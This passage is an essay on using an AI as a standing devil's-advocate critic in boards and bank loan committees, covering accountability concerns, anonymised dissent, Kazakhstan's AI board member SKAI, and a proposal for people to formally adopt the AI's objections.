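One objection to a standing AI critic is that a person should be accountable for every challenge. Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at a firm that administers board meetings, told Birchall that the law can't hold a bot personally responsible. A director who opposes a loan risks some reputation and friendship, so colleagues can infer that the director is serious. They may discount an AI's challenge because the AI risks nothing by making it.

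An AI critic may also give people an excuse to keep quiet. The head of Diligent, which sells software to boards, sees it as an advantage of AI that no director has to play devil's advocate, because boards can avoid "awkward" arguments. But directors may prepare more carefully to answer a colleague, who would be annoyed by a poor answer, than to answer a program they can close.

The opposing view is that requiring a human owner brings back the fear that silences human critics. Roberts argues that people respond differently to dissent when it does not visibly come from a person. An AI will also raise the same objection to the chief executive's favourite project as to a junior officer's, if its instructions make it hold firm under pressure. Somebody could still intimidate the people who configure the AI, but there are few of them, and the bank knows in advance whom to protect.

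*AI-Mediated Devil's Advocate System for Inclusive Group Decision-Making* (2025) describes a design in which an AI voices people's minority views without revealing whose they are. In a later Korean experiment, however, relaying views this way made junior members feel less safe.

Giving the AI a vote would not solve the problem either, and the Promoter of the Faith did his job without one. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund appointed an AI called SKAI as a voting member of its board in 2025, and it voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

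Guidance is only starting to appear. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026) gives public officials three principles for checking how chatbots influence their decisions, and encourages them to adapt these to their work. In a survey by the software company Board Intelligence, 49 percent of directors said their boards were actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making.

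The bank could let the AI raise objections and people adopt them. The loan officer would have to answer each of the AI's objections briefly in writing. If any committee member adopted an objection by signing it, the officer would have to answer it in person, and the committee would vote on whether the answer was good enough. The member would be responsible for judging that the objection deserved the committee's time, but wouldn't have to find it or be the first to raise it. If members adopted no objections all year, either the loans were unusually sound or the members had stopped listening, and the planted applications would help the auditors tell which.
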